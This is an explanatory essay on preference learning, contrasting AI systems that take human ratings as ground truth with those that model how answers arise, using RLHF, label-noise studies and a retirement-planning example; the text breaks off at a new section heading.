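# Modelling human preferences inside an AI's world model instead of trusting human answers

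## Two ways for an AI to use what people tell it

Preference learning is the branch of AI research that tries to get a system to do what people want when nobody can write down in full what that is. The system has to learn this from people, mostly from their answers, meaning anything they say or choose when asked, including ratings and choices between two outputs. Designers disagree about how the system should treat these answers. One approach treats them as ground truth, data that counts as correct by definition and against which the system scores everything else. The other treats each answer as an event produced by a person with preferences, beliefs, moods and limits. The AI has a model of that person, and any part of the model may be wrong.

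Suppose a planning assistant is helping a 45-year-old woman decide how to spend the rest of her working life. It has drawn up two plans. In one, she keeps her current job until 65 and retires on a full pension. In the other, she moves to the coast in five years and lives on much less money. The assistant asks her which is better, and she types "the coast". It is ten at night, and her messages show that she has had a bad day at work.

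If the assistant takes answers as ground truth, it stores the reply as a label that ranks the coast above the job. If a later version of the assistant ranks the job higher, that counts as an error, and training will correct it. The bad day has no effect, because nothing in the design connects it with the label.

An assistant that treats the reply as an event needs a world model, an internal representation of how things work that it uses to predict and plan. Here the world model includes coastal house prices, the pension rules and the woman herself. Before she replies, the assistant has a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis about what she wants. It might give a 50% probability that she prefers the coast and 50% that she prefers the job. It also needs an answer model, the part of the world model that gives the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. For example, if she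 prefers the coast, she might type "the coast" 90% of the time. If she prefers the job, she might still type it 60% of the time after a day like this one, but only 10% of the time on an ordinary day.

The assistant then applies Bayes' rule. The coast hypothesis gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the job hypothesis gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the revised probability of the coast, called the posterior, is 0.45 out of 0.75, or 60%. On an ordinary day, the same answer would have taken the assistant to 90%. The figures are invented, but the rule for combining them is general. It does more than discount people's answers, because an answer that goes against the likely distortion moves the estimate further than one that goes along with it. Had she typed "the job" on that same bad evening, against her mood, the assistant would have reached 80% for the job.

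### Verdict, measurement or event

The assistant can also treat the woman's reply as a measurement with a known error, like a thermometer reading. This is a middle course between taking the reply as correct and modelling the woman who gave it. If the assistant assumes that people answer wrongly one time in ten, whatever the question or the hour, then the reply "the coast" makes it 90% confident that she wants the coast, on any evening of the year.

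For a single reply, this differs only modestly from modelling the bad day. The difference grows when the assistant repeats the question. If slips are independent of one another, two replies of "the coast" give odds of 81 to 1, and ten give odds of about 3.5 billion to 1. An assistant that models the bad day stays near 60% even after asking ten times in one evening, because whatever produced the first reply will probably produce the other nine, so it would do better to wait until Saturday.

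Treating a person's answer as a verdict and treating it as a measurement both rely on what alignment researchers might call a trusted human channel. The designers decide in advance what the input from people means and how reliable it is, and the AI never revises either. Allowing for error doesn't change this if the error estimate is fixed, just as a thermometer with a printed error margin is still a trusted instrument. The AI can use other evidence to conclude that a particular person is less reliable on a particular question than it had supposed only if it treats the reply as an event with causes.

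### What RLHF already allows for

The most common method in practice is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well under a reward model fitted to human comparisons. It came into use for questions that have no answer key. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT. No fact settles which poem is better, so RLHF uses people's choices as "an indirect metric for the target reward".

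The procedure has two stages. People first look at pairs of outputs and pick one from each pair, and the developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives every output a number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn high numbers. The link between the choices and the numbers is normally the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

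P(person picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

How often the person picks A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they pick it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2.2, about 90%. Fitting the reward model means looking for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable.

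RLHF does not assume that every answer is correct. The formula allows for a rater picking the worse poem, and makes this more likely when the poems are close in quality. A designer can also add a small chance that the rater picks at random. RLHF therefore treats an answer like a thermometer reading, as a measurement with some error, though the error depends on how far apart the poems are.

The formula includes only the gap between the two rewards. It has no term for the time of day, the rater's knowledge of the subject or the confident tone of one output, so if these sway a choice, their effect ends up in the reward. The formula therefore cannot distinguish a mistake that most raters share from a shared preference. Suppose that 80% of raters, comparing pairs of long-term plans, choose the one with the more assured wording, but on full consideration would find the plans equally good. The fitted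 reward of the assured plan settles about 1.4 above the other. A hundred thousand more comparisons would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not move it towards zero.

Lambert lists several ways in which real comparisons depart from the idealized case. Raters' preferences shift as they label many examples in a row, but the training procedure treats the examples as independent. The visual layout of the options influences the choice. Preferences also drift with experience, whereas reinforcement learning was developed around fixed rewards. He writes that modelling preferences at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". He also mentions a view, held by a minority of economists and not reflected in RLHF, that preferences are prohibitively hard to measure because people have preferences about their own preferences (meta-preferences)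 and about other people's.

In RLHF's defence, practitioners mostly judge it, as Lambert says, by whether the trained model gets better at particular skills, and much less by how faithfully the model captures anyone's values. That is a reasonable standard for goldfish poems, because what most raters like is probably close to what most users will like, and a shared bias towards rhyme does little harm. The woman choosing between the coast and the job is in a different position, because she will live with the plan long after the evening she approved it.

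Developers could also add terms to the formula for fatigue or for each rater's expertise, and each term would bring RLHF closer to an answer model. The designs therefore differ in degree. How much they differ depends on whether the designers fix the account of human error beforehand or let the AI revise it as it learns, and on whether the errors average out.

### The 2019 exchange

An argument in a comment thread set out these positions early and unusually plainly. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had published a research agenda for building up a person's overall preferences from many small judgements of the form "A is better than B". Charlie Steiner, who writes independently on value learning (the study of how an AI could learn what people want), gave a friendly but doubtful response in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). One of his complaints was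 that Armstrong's scheme had no explicit model of the human to hold the judgements together, and instead relied repeatedly on "amnesiac single-shot modules" to do the modelling.

One commenter thought that Steiner's worries all came down to generalisation, a learner's ability to do well on cases it has not seen. The commenter argued that everyone in machine learning already works on this, and that if general AI requires better generalisation anyway, people who want to make it safe can count on having it. The commenter also repeated a remark by the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow that the field has been working on alignment for decades, since object recognition, for instance, is learning people's preferences about how to categorise images.

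Steiner answered that the power to generalise does not come from the algorithm alone. His example was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a neural network. Dropout helps in image recognition because the boundaries between categories of image tend to be smooth, and people knew that and built it in. Human values likewise require one particular generalisation out of the many that fit the data, and specifying it would take people hard, complicated work.

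The commenter thought the work could be easy. The system should find every interpretation of the evidence that seems reasonable, construct cases where the interpretations conflict, and ask people about those cases until few interpretations remain. This is active learning, which Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, described in notes of conversations with AI researchers as a learning algorithm requesting labelled examples. A spam filter does this when it asks its user about the one message it cannot classify and not about the hundred obvious ones. The planning assistant might interpret the woman's past decisions as showing either that she values security or that she values control over her own time. Both interpretations predict most of what she has done, but they make different predictions about the coast, so the assistant asks about that.

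Steiner replied, "Ah, but I don't trust humans to be a trusted source," at least on the question of what an AI should do with everything it could ever reach. He thought people cannot reliably say what they value through a text channel, even with prompting. He also thought an AI that copied human behaviour perfectly, including on moral questions, would still be a failure, because copying is not enough for the situations the future could bring.

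Steiner then distinguished three ways a system might generalise from a large set of people's answers to moral questions. It might predict further answers to questions of the same sort, which is how most image classifiers generalise. It might predict answers about situations unlike any in the set. Steiner compared this to seeing the numbers from 0 to 20 in binary and then having to produce 33, which takes six binary digits when no number up to 20 needs more than five. Or it might give better answers than the people it learned from, as some game-playing agents learn from human demonstrations of Atari games and end up far above human level. He said that systems that manage this often fill in a model of the human expert, which researchers usually wrote by hand in the examples of the time. Progress in the first kind of generalisation would not produce the other two.

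The assistant could predict what the woman will say about another pair of pension options, or what she would say about a way of life nobody has yet offered her. It could also find the plan she would want after full consideration, even if she would say something else tonight.

The commenter did not accept that this was a new kind of problem. Steiner had cited an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which moral theories that agree about everyday life disagree wildly about extreme cases. The commenter saw this as distributional shift, a familiar problem in which the cases a system meets in use differ from those in its training data. The commenter argued that nobody had yet needed special methods for learning human preferences, which suggested that the problem was not fundamentally different. The system should learn how people sort an AI's behaviour into desired and undesired, and active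 learning could help it go beyond copying people's labels to producing labels they would wish they had thought of themselves. The commenter also asked where Steiner's distrust would end, because if no human judgement is good enough to act on, then people cannot be trusted to build the AI correctly either, and "we might as well just give up now".

Steiner agreed about distributional shift but added that people suffer from it too. They also protect their self-image, which can lead them to say foolish things about remote situations, and some pairs of complicated options are hard to compare. The worst outcome he could see was that an AI that always asked about whatever it was least sure of would drift into asking people hard questions and treating their answers as strong evidence. He wanted the AI to take this into account, and he was fairly sure this meant it should "model the human and treat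 preferences as objects in the model".

Steiner's argument is stronger on one central point. Distributional shift can affect the learner or the people labelling its data, and new labels fix only the learner's problem. If people can't judge the unfamiliar cases reliably, their new labels will contain the same errors. Ordinary supervised learning can't detect those errors, because it tests the result against the same kind of labels. The commenter's proposal can therefore move from copying labels to improving on them only if some of the rival interpretations differ about when the person goes wrong, as well as about what the person wants. If they do, the proposal is still viable and close to Steiner's own, which is an active learner with an answer model.

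The answer model also changes which questions the AI asks. Information theory measures a question's value by how much uncertainty the answer is expected to remove, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no question. If the assistant assumes a flat error rate of one in ten, its question about the coast is worth about 0.53 bits, which makes it attractive to ask. Under the answer model for the bad day, the same question is worth about 0.09 bits. An assistant that knew this would ask something she can answer well even when tired, such as how often she sees the friends she would be leaving behind.

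The commenter's question about hopelessness was fair, but an AI that distrusts answers in this way can still learn from them. The woman's reply raises its estimate from 50% to 60%. The modelling approach relies on the figures of nine in ten and six in ten rather than on the reply itself, and the AI has to get those figures from somewhere. Steiner could name methods that already contained a model of the person, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour and which, Lambert notes, the RLHF literature seldom mentions. But he had no procedure for learning how and when people err. Without one, an assistant may set the six in ten too high and discount the reply of a woman who meant exactly what she typed. If it sets that figure at nine in ten, her reply will not change its estimate at all.

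## Which questions human answers can settle

How much an assistant should discount a reply depends largely on what it asked. If it asks the woman whether she would like her pension monthly or once a year, she knows what both would be like, the options differ in one respect, and she will probably say the same next week. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, name three conditions that make a reply a fair measurement: people understand the question in the same way, they held a view before anyone asked, and the way it is asked does not distort that view. They accept that many RLHF comparisons come close to this, particularly when one output is plainly better. The remaining errors are mostly slips, which average out with more replies.

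The question about the coast meets none of these conditions comfortably.

### Where the errors come from

She has never lived by the sea on a small income, and people judge worst in situations unlike any they have met. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018), the essay that Steiner had cited, offers an explanation. Grip strength and arm strength are correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. If the correlation is 0.8, someone three standard deviations above average in arm strength is typically only 2.4 above average in grip, and in a large group somebody else will usually have a stronger grip. Different measures of happiness likewise put different countries at the top. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion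 people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is.

Alexander thinks that people learn a word like "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and that several rules fit those cases equally well. Two people can learn slightly different rules, agree on 99.9% of the questions they meet, and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier. Each will have an opinion, though nothing they learned settles the question. He believes moral judgement works the same way. Every moral theory condemns stealing from the poor, and the theories disagree only about what to do with enormous power. One person can also be torn between the theories. Alexander intuitively wants an outcome that satisfies all of them together, so he finds an extreme outcome repugnant whichever theory it follows.

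This is a particular problem for an AI that plans, because it searches for the highest-scoring option, and the highest scores lie at the extremes. In the woman's life so far, money, company and control over her own time have mostly risen and fallen together. An assistant that compares ten thousand plans will find some that give her a great deal of one and almost none of the others. She can say whether she likes such a plan, but she has little experience on which to base her answer.

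Some questions are hard even though every part of them is familiar. The two plans differ in income, housing, health care, company and a dozen other respects, and nobody can weigh all of these at once. Ghafouri and colleagues review work in which psychologists found that people in this position form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The woman may think of different things on another evening and give a different answer, even though what she cares about hasn't changed.

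Her self-image can also shape her answer. If the assistant asks whether her mother should move in with her at the coast, she may say yes because she would think badly of a daughter who said no. People also answer questions on which they have no view, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers hardly predicted the later ones, which suggests that many respondents had no opinion to report.

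### Asking for one preference in two ways

A change in wording can alter people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues give the standard example, in which people judge a treatment with a "90% survival rate" differently from one with a "10% mortality rate".

The format of the question can even reverse a preference. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in a classic 1971 experiment with 173 undergraduates and six pairs of bets. The bets in each pair had nearly the same average value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. A student who prefers the safe bet ought to ask more for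 it. But 127 of the students, or 73%, put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to a difference in what people attend to when pricing a bet and when choosing between bets. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards too little, which favours the long shot. Someone choosing gives more weight to the chance of winning. Carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions, but they ran mostly one way.

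This is worse for an AI's designer than ordinary noise. An assistant that only offered choices would record a steady preference for safe bets, while one that only asked for prices would record a steady preference for long shots. More data of the same kind would make either assistant more confident in its conclusion. An assistant that used both formats would discover the conflict but would still have to interpret it. The student might prefer one bet and misreport that preference in one format, or might have had no preference until asked.

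### How consistently people label

Recent studies have looked for these effects in the kind of data used to train language models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to a query and reported which they would rather receive, on a scale with "much better" and "slightly better" options for each response. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, but in only 17 of the 29 cases (58.6%) where their first preference had been slight. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but one would expect slight preferences to be less stable, and the researchers used only the strong ones when they later tested models.

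This is not by itself a problem for RLHF, because the Bradley–Terry formula already predicts that people will waver when two options are close. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can defensibly train on that as a weak preference. They object that the formula doesn't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reply that depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. They examined two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and report that the inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

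These large shifts show that the labels depend heavily on whose answers a developer keeps, but not that the filtered labels are closer to what people want. An annotator may give inconsistent ratings because they are inattentive, or because they recognise that the case is hard. If the second reason is common, filtering out inconsistent annotators leaves the developer with people who don't notice the difficulty.

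Evidence suggests that people are poor at recognising when their own answers are unreliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. Wu then ran a more direct test on a standard labelling task. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better response in each pair. After some of the choices, Wu showed the worker a single response on a new page, said the worker had selected it, and asked why. Four times per worker, Wu showed the response they had rejected.

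Workers did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. One worker had chosen a response that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet brighter than anything but the sun and moon, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate. When workers missed a swap, their justifications were as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write.

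The study gives little reason to think that the workers' original choices were arbitrary. The page no longer showed the two responses side by side, so workers had to remember a stranger's text well to notice the swap. Some described the response they had originally picked without mentioning that it was gone, and others may have suspected a fault and decided it wasn't worth reporting. A real labelling platform would also have recorded the choice before any swap. However, the study does give good reason to distrust fluent explanations and apparent confidence as signs that a person knows what they want, and an assistant would naturally look for these signs in a text conversation.

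### How asking about the hardest cases can go wrong

Steiner did not work through how an AI that asks about whatever it is least sure of would come to overrate weak answers, but this is easy to show with made-up numbers.

Suppose the planning assistant has a hundred two-answer questions for the woman and starts undecided on all of them. Her replies match what she would want after full consideration 95% of the time on eighty of the questions, but only 55% of the time on the other twenty. The assistant cannot tell the two groups apart and assumes her replies match 90% of the time on every question. It always asks the question it is least sure about, and drops a question once she has given one answer two more times than the other, at which point it is about 99% confident in that answer.

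The assistant begins by asking each question twice, and drops those to which the woman gives the same reply both times. That removes about 90% of the easy questions and about half of the hard ones. About eight easy questions and ten hard ones remain, so the hard share rises from 20% to 57%. After two more replies to each of those, about five hard questions and fewer than one easy question remain, and the hard share is 87%. This happens without anyone telling the assistant to seek out hard questions, because it drops most of the easy ones first.

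When it finishes, the assistant is about 99% confident on every question, but it is right on 99.7% of the easy questions and only 60% of the hard ones. Its confidence implies one error in the hundred questions, and it makes about eight, nearly all on hard questions. With the correct error rates, it would have guessed no more accurately from the same replies, but its confidence would have reflected how unreliable they were. Two matching replies to a hard question would have left it 60% confident, and to reach 99% it would have needed 22 more replies for one answer than for the other.

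The loop is worse if the woman errs for a lasting reason, such as her wish to be a good daughter. She then gives the same mistaken answer twice, and the assistant drops the question without ever seeing a sign that it was hard. Steiner also mentioned this possibility, that people may appear to answer hard questions with certainty.

RLHF has some protection against the first version of the loop. Its reward model fits the gap between two outputs' scores to the raters' replies instead of assuming a fixed error rate of one in ten, so the gap shrinks towards zero if raters split evenly. Wu saw the gap shrink when training reward models on labels with a random portion reversed. For a small model, the average gap halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for a larger one, at about 33%. The small model also became less confident in general. Fitting the gap to replies does not protect against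 mistakes that most raters share.

Active-learning researchers have recognised parts of the problem. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard method assumes each case has one true label, annotators supply it without error, and all cases are equally difficult. All three assumptions are doubtful for questions about what people want. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) adds that human labellers tend to make mistakes on the same cases a classifier is unsure of, so a learner that seeks out those cases may collect more errors than one that picks at random.

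### Uy's simulation

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tested how much harm this does. The experiment compared random selection of the examples to be labelled with uncertainty sampling, which picks those closest to the line the learner currently draws between two classes. Uy used three public datasets, on breast tumours, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. The learner was logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. It started with 20 correct labels and acquired more in batches of five until it had 120. Uy repeated each condition with 100 random seeds.

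Uy then corrupted the new labels at average rates of up to 30%, in two ways. Under the first, every label had the same chance of being wrong. Under the second, the chance q for an example rose with its difficulty d:

q = ρ + γ(d − average d)

Here ρ is the average error rate and γ sets how steeply errors rise with difficulty. Uy measured difficulty with a separate model that the learner had no access to, and chose γ so that q always stayed below 45%. For instance, if the average difficulty is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, an average error rate of 10% means errors on about 2% of the easiest examples and 41% of the hardest.

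With correct labels, asking about uncertain cases raised accuracy on all three datasets, by an average of 1.09 to 1.77 percentage points over the run. If the loop does serious damage, errors concentrated on hard cases should reduce this advantage more than evenly spread errors do. On the tumour data, they reduced it by 0.84 to 1.26 points more at six of the eight error rates. On the banknote and telescope data, Uy found no reliable difference at any rate. The average advantage did not fall below zero on any dataset, even with 30% of labels wrong.

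Uy also tested whether errors near the dividing line do more harm than errors elsewhere. In this comparison, uncertainty sampling received evenly spread errors, at a rate set to give it about as many wrong labels as before. The errors clustered near the line did not do the predicted extra harm, and on the telescope data they were significantly less harmful at two of the rates. The number of errors alone may have hurt the learner on the tumour data, although Uy says the comparison can't prove this.

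This counts against the simplest form of the worry, that seeking out hard cases is self-defeating for a learner. On this evidence it would be a mistake to replace active learning with random questions. But the simulation has two things that a designer lacks when the questions concern values. It starts with 20 labels that are certainly correct, and it scores the learner against correct labels at the end, which is how Uy can tell that the advantage survived. The simulation also measures accuracy, whereas the assistant in the example above went wrong mainly in how confident it was.

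The most important difference is the 45% ceiling on errors. It makes the correct label the more likely one even on the hardest example, so the labels on hard cases still point weakly in the right direction. People's errors have no such ceiling. In the bet experiment, most of the students who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher, so at least one of their two answers didn't express what they wanted. Wu came closer to this case by reversing all the labels on the 30% of pairs where the reward model's scores were closest. This nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gap in scores left it largely intact. Wu's test is too harsh, because real raters are unlikely to be wrong about every close pair, and Uy's is probably too mild. Which test is the better guide depends on how many hard questions people get wrong more often than right, and neither experiment measures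 that.

In a secondary result, Uy found that uncertainty sampling on the telescope data with correct labels improved the yes-or-no verdicts by 1.12 points but made the ranking of examples worse. When Uy allowed 10% false alarms, the share of true signals the learner found was 9.23 points lower than with random sampling. A planner relies on ranking because it acts on the top-ranked option. If this pattern holds for preferences, which a single dataset cannot show, an assistant could become better at saying which plans are acceptable but worse at finding the best one.

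### Spotting hard cases and allowing more time

The commenter who argued with Steiner under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* replied that a system does not need to generalise perfectly, as long as it can notice when its models may not apply and ask for clarification. Taylor et al. (2016) had already listed the first part of this as a research problem, which they described as training systems to detect and report cases that their training data leave largely undetermined. The natural extension is to give people more time and help with the cases that the system reports.

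A case can be unfamiliar to the system but easy for the person, or the reverse. The assistant may not know which of two villages the woman would prefer, while she can tell it at once because her sister lives in one of them. It may have been trained on thousands of accounts of people retiring to the coast, so the question is familiar to it but still hard for her. Ahadi and colleagues assume that labellers become less reliable as the classifier becomes less sure. That is a sensible first guess for sorting warranty claims, one of the tasks they tested, but much less safe for questions about how somebody wants to live.

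An assistant therefore needs to estimate how hard a question is for her, separately from its own uncertainty. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checks that require no answer key. The assistant can ask again after some days, change the wording, reverse the order of the options, or see whether the reply fits what she says and does elsewhere. These checks would catch an answer she gave on a bad evening, and asking for both a choice and a price would catch the reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. But the checks require extra questions, and they can miss an error she makes consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and would pass any test of consistency over time.

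The remedies for hard questions in ordinary labelling don't carry over well to the assistant. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, note that hard examples tend to lie close together, and have the learner draw less often from regions where it suspects many wrong labels. That is reasonable when the aim is good average accuracy over many images, but the woman has one retirement to plan, and the assistant can't improve the plan by asking about something else. Ahadi and colleagues send ambiguous cases to the most accurate labellers, but the assistant can ask no one more accurate than she is about her own preferences.

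More time is a better remedy for at least some of the errors. It helps if she was tired or had too many features to weigh at once. She could look at both budgets on a Saturday morning, and she could rent a cottage on the coast for two weeks in February to make an unfamiliar case slightly familiar. Careful reasoning has also served people well in many situations where their first reactions were a poor guide, though researchers dispute how much such help improves judgement when nobody can check the result.

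More time to think helps less in the cases that Alexander describes. He has thought about them at length and still finds both options repugnant, because he formed the concepts he would use to decide in situations where the options did not conflict. One reader replied to the essay that we should refuse such dilemmas and keep the world in a state where moral choices have answers. An assistant can partly follow that advice by preferring plans close enough to the woman's experience for her answers to be meaningful. But it would then pass over every plan she cannot judge, including any she would have come to like best.

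## Modelling how an answer comes about

An assistant can ask the woman about a life she has never tried, provided it accounts for how little it may learn from her reply. On the bad evening, it used two invented figures, nine in ten and six in ten, for how often she would type "the coast". A working system needs a formula that produces such figures for any person and any question.

### Noisy choice

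Most researchers start from the Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a physicist who used the same formula for gas molecules. It describes people who choose better options more often, but not every time. If r(i) is the reward of option i, then

P(person picks i) = exp(β × r(i)) / (sum of exp(β × r(j)) over every option j on offer)

The number β, which researchers call the person's rationality, sets how closely choices follow rewards. Suppose three plans are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the woman. If β is 0, she picks each a third of the time. If β is 1, she picks the best plan 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. If β is 3, she picks the best plan 95% of the time. With two options and β set to 1, the choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula.

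In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that people give each option a score with some random error, for example from carelessness, and pick the option with the highest score. If the errors follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, people choose exactly as the Boltzmann formula predicts. If the errors are also independent each time and favour no option, which rules out people being misled, the better option is always the more likely choice, and enough repeated answers will reveal it.

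A designer can loosen the model by letting β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews methods that fit one β to all feedback, or a different β to each kind, such as comparisons and corrections. It proposes varying β with the particular responses a person is judging, so that a choice counts as weaker evidence where a bias seems likely. But with any β above zero, the model still predicts that people favour the better option. Under this formula, the students who chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot could have done so only by chance. To describe their answers, the answer model needs a term for influences unrelated to how good the options are.

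### Close or hidden

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds such a term and lets β differ from one comparison to the next. The idea comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which finding things out takes effort and people stop once further effort no longer seems worthwhile. In Xing's model,

log-odds of picking A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

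Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so 0 means an even chance and a negative number means B is more likely to be chosen. The values are those the person would assign after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier is never negative, and it is small when the difference between the options takes a lot of effort to find. The default covers anything that draws people towards an option regardless of its merits, such as its position on the screen or a familiar layout. Xing derives a formula of this form for a person choosing based on particular evidence, and treats applying it to average choices as an approximation that the theory motivates but does not prove.

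Suppose the assistant shows the woman two flats in the same seaside street. The true difference in their worth to her is only 0.2, and she compares them carefully, so her attention multiplier is 1. The log-odds of her picking the better flat are 0.2, so she picks it 55% of the time. The assistant then shows her two pension plans that differ in a clause on page 14. The difference is worth 2 to her, but she skims the documents, so her attention multiplier is only 0.1. The log-odds are again 0.2, and she picks the better plan 55% of the time.

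Xing calls the choice between the flats "hard because close" and the choice between the pensions "hard because hidden". A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula would give both pairs the same small difference in reward, although choosing the wrong pension would cost her ten times as much as choosing the wrong flat. A default can make the hidden case worse, and so can an attractive layout. If the layout adds 0.5 to the log-odds of her choosing the worse pension, she picks the better one only 43% of the time.

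Hidden differences are particularly likely when people judge AI systems. A response can be fluent but subtly misleading, or a plan can look helpful but cause trouble years later. Xing recommends being most suspicious of an even split among raters when the comparison concerns safety, because they may have missed the difference that matters.

### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also spoil a ranking when most people get every comparison right. In Xing's example, three options have true values of 2, 1 and 0 and there are no defaults. With one set of attention multipliers, the comparisons come out as follows.

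| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log-odds for the better option | People picking the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right in all three pairs, and A is the best option. But if developers collect equal numbers of answers for each pair and fit the Bradley–Terry formula, A gets a score of about 0.98, B gets 1.11 and C gets 0. The fitted reward model ranks B first, so a system trained on it will learn to produce B.

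This happens because the scores must lie on a single scale. If A is 0.4 above B, and B is 2.0 above C, then A should be 2.4 above C, but people's choices put it only 0.4 above. No set of scores can reproduce all three figures, so the fitted scores only approximate them. B's easy win over C raises B's score, and A's narrow win over C keeps A's score down. Xing proves that scores can reproduce a set of choices exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Here they add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0.

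More answers about the same pairs would not change the ranking, but answers about an extra pair can make it wrong. If the developers had compared only A with B and A with C, the fitted scores would have put A first. Adding the answers about B and C, which are mostly correct, moves B above A.

Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate people's values from their attention and defaults, so a designer cannot repair this by estimating all three from choices. Suppose 60% of people pick A over B, so that the log-odds are about 0.4. A may be better by 0.4, with people fully attentive. It may be better by 4, with an attention multiplier of 0.1. Or B may be better by 1, with people fully attentive and a default of 1.4 in A's favour. All three explanations predict 60%, so collecting more answers won't distinguish them. A larger network won't help either, because for any values a designer proposes,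 some set of defaults makes them fit the choices exactly. If the designer could rule out defaults, the majority choice in each pair would show which option is better, but not by how much. Other researchers have proved similar, broader results about what can be inferred from behaviour.

### Votes and response times

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for one. The data covered 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

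If every model had a single underlying score, the log-odds would add up to zero around each loop, apart from chance. Xing found that 4.2% of the pattern in the log-odds could not be reproduced by any set of scores. To see how much chance alone would produce, Xing generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The average was 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the sets reached 4.2%. This is fairly strong evidence against a single scale, but it depends on how one handles ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a vote for both models, the result fell just short of the usual standard of significance, and it weakened further when Xing also included pairs with few comparisons.

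It is weaker evidence that attention is the cause. The votes pool many people and many prompts, and pooling can create loops even if every voter attends perfectly to every answer. Xing acknowledges this, and also that the platform chose which pairs to compare. The misfit is small. Using single scores lowers predictive accuracy by 0.0034 bits per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after allowing for noise, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts votes very well. This test can't show how well the scores match what voters would want on reflection. For example, a default that favours one model equally in every comparison adds nothing to the total around any loop, so the test would not detect it.

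Xing's other test used a perception experiment in which the right answer was known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Some people's choices were six times as sensitive to the true difference as others'. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, close to the effect of one full step in accuracy on the experiment's scale. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

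Developers could therefore learn something by recording how long raters take, as Xing suggests they do. But the experiment does not show that response times would expose a hidden difference, because nothing in it was hidden the way a clause on page 14 is. A slow reply from the woman probably means she finds the options close, but if she never reaches page 14, she may reply quickly and find the choice easy.

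### Mistaken beliefs and unsettled tastes

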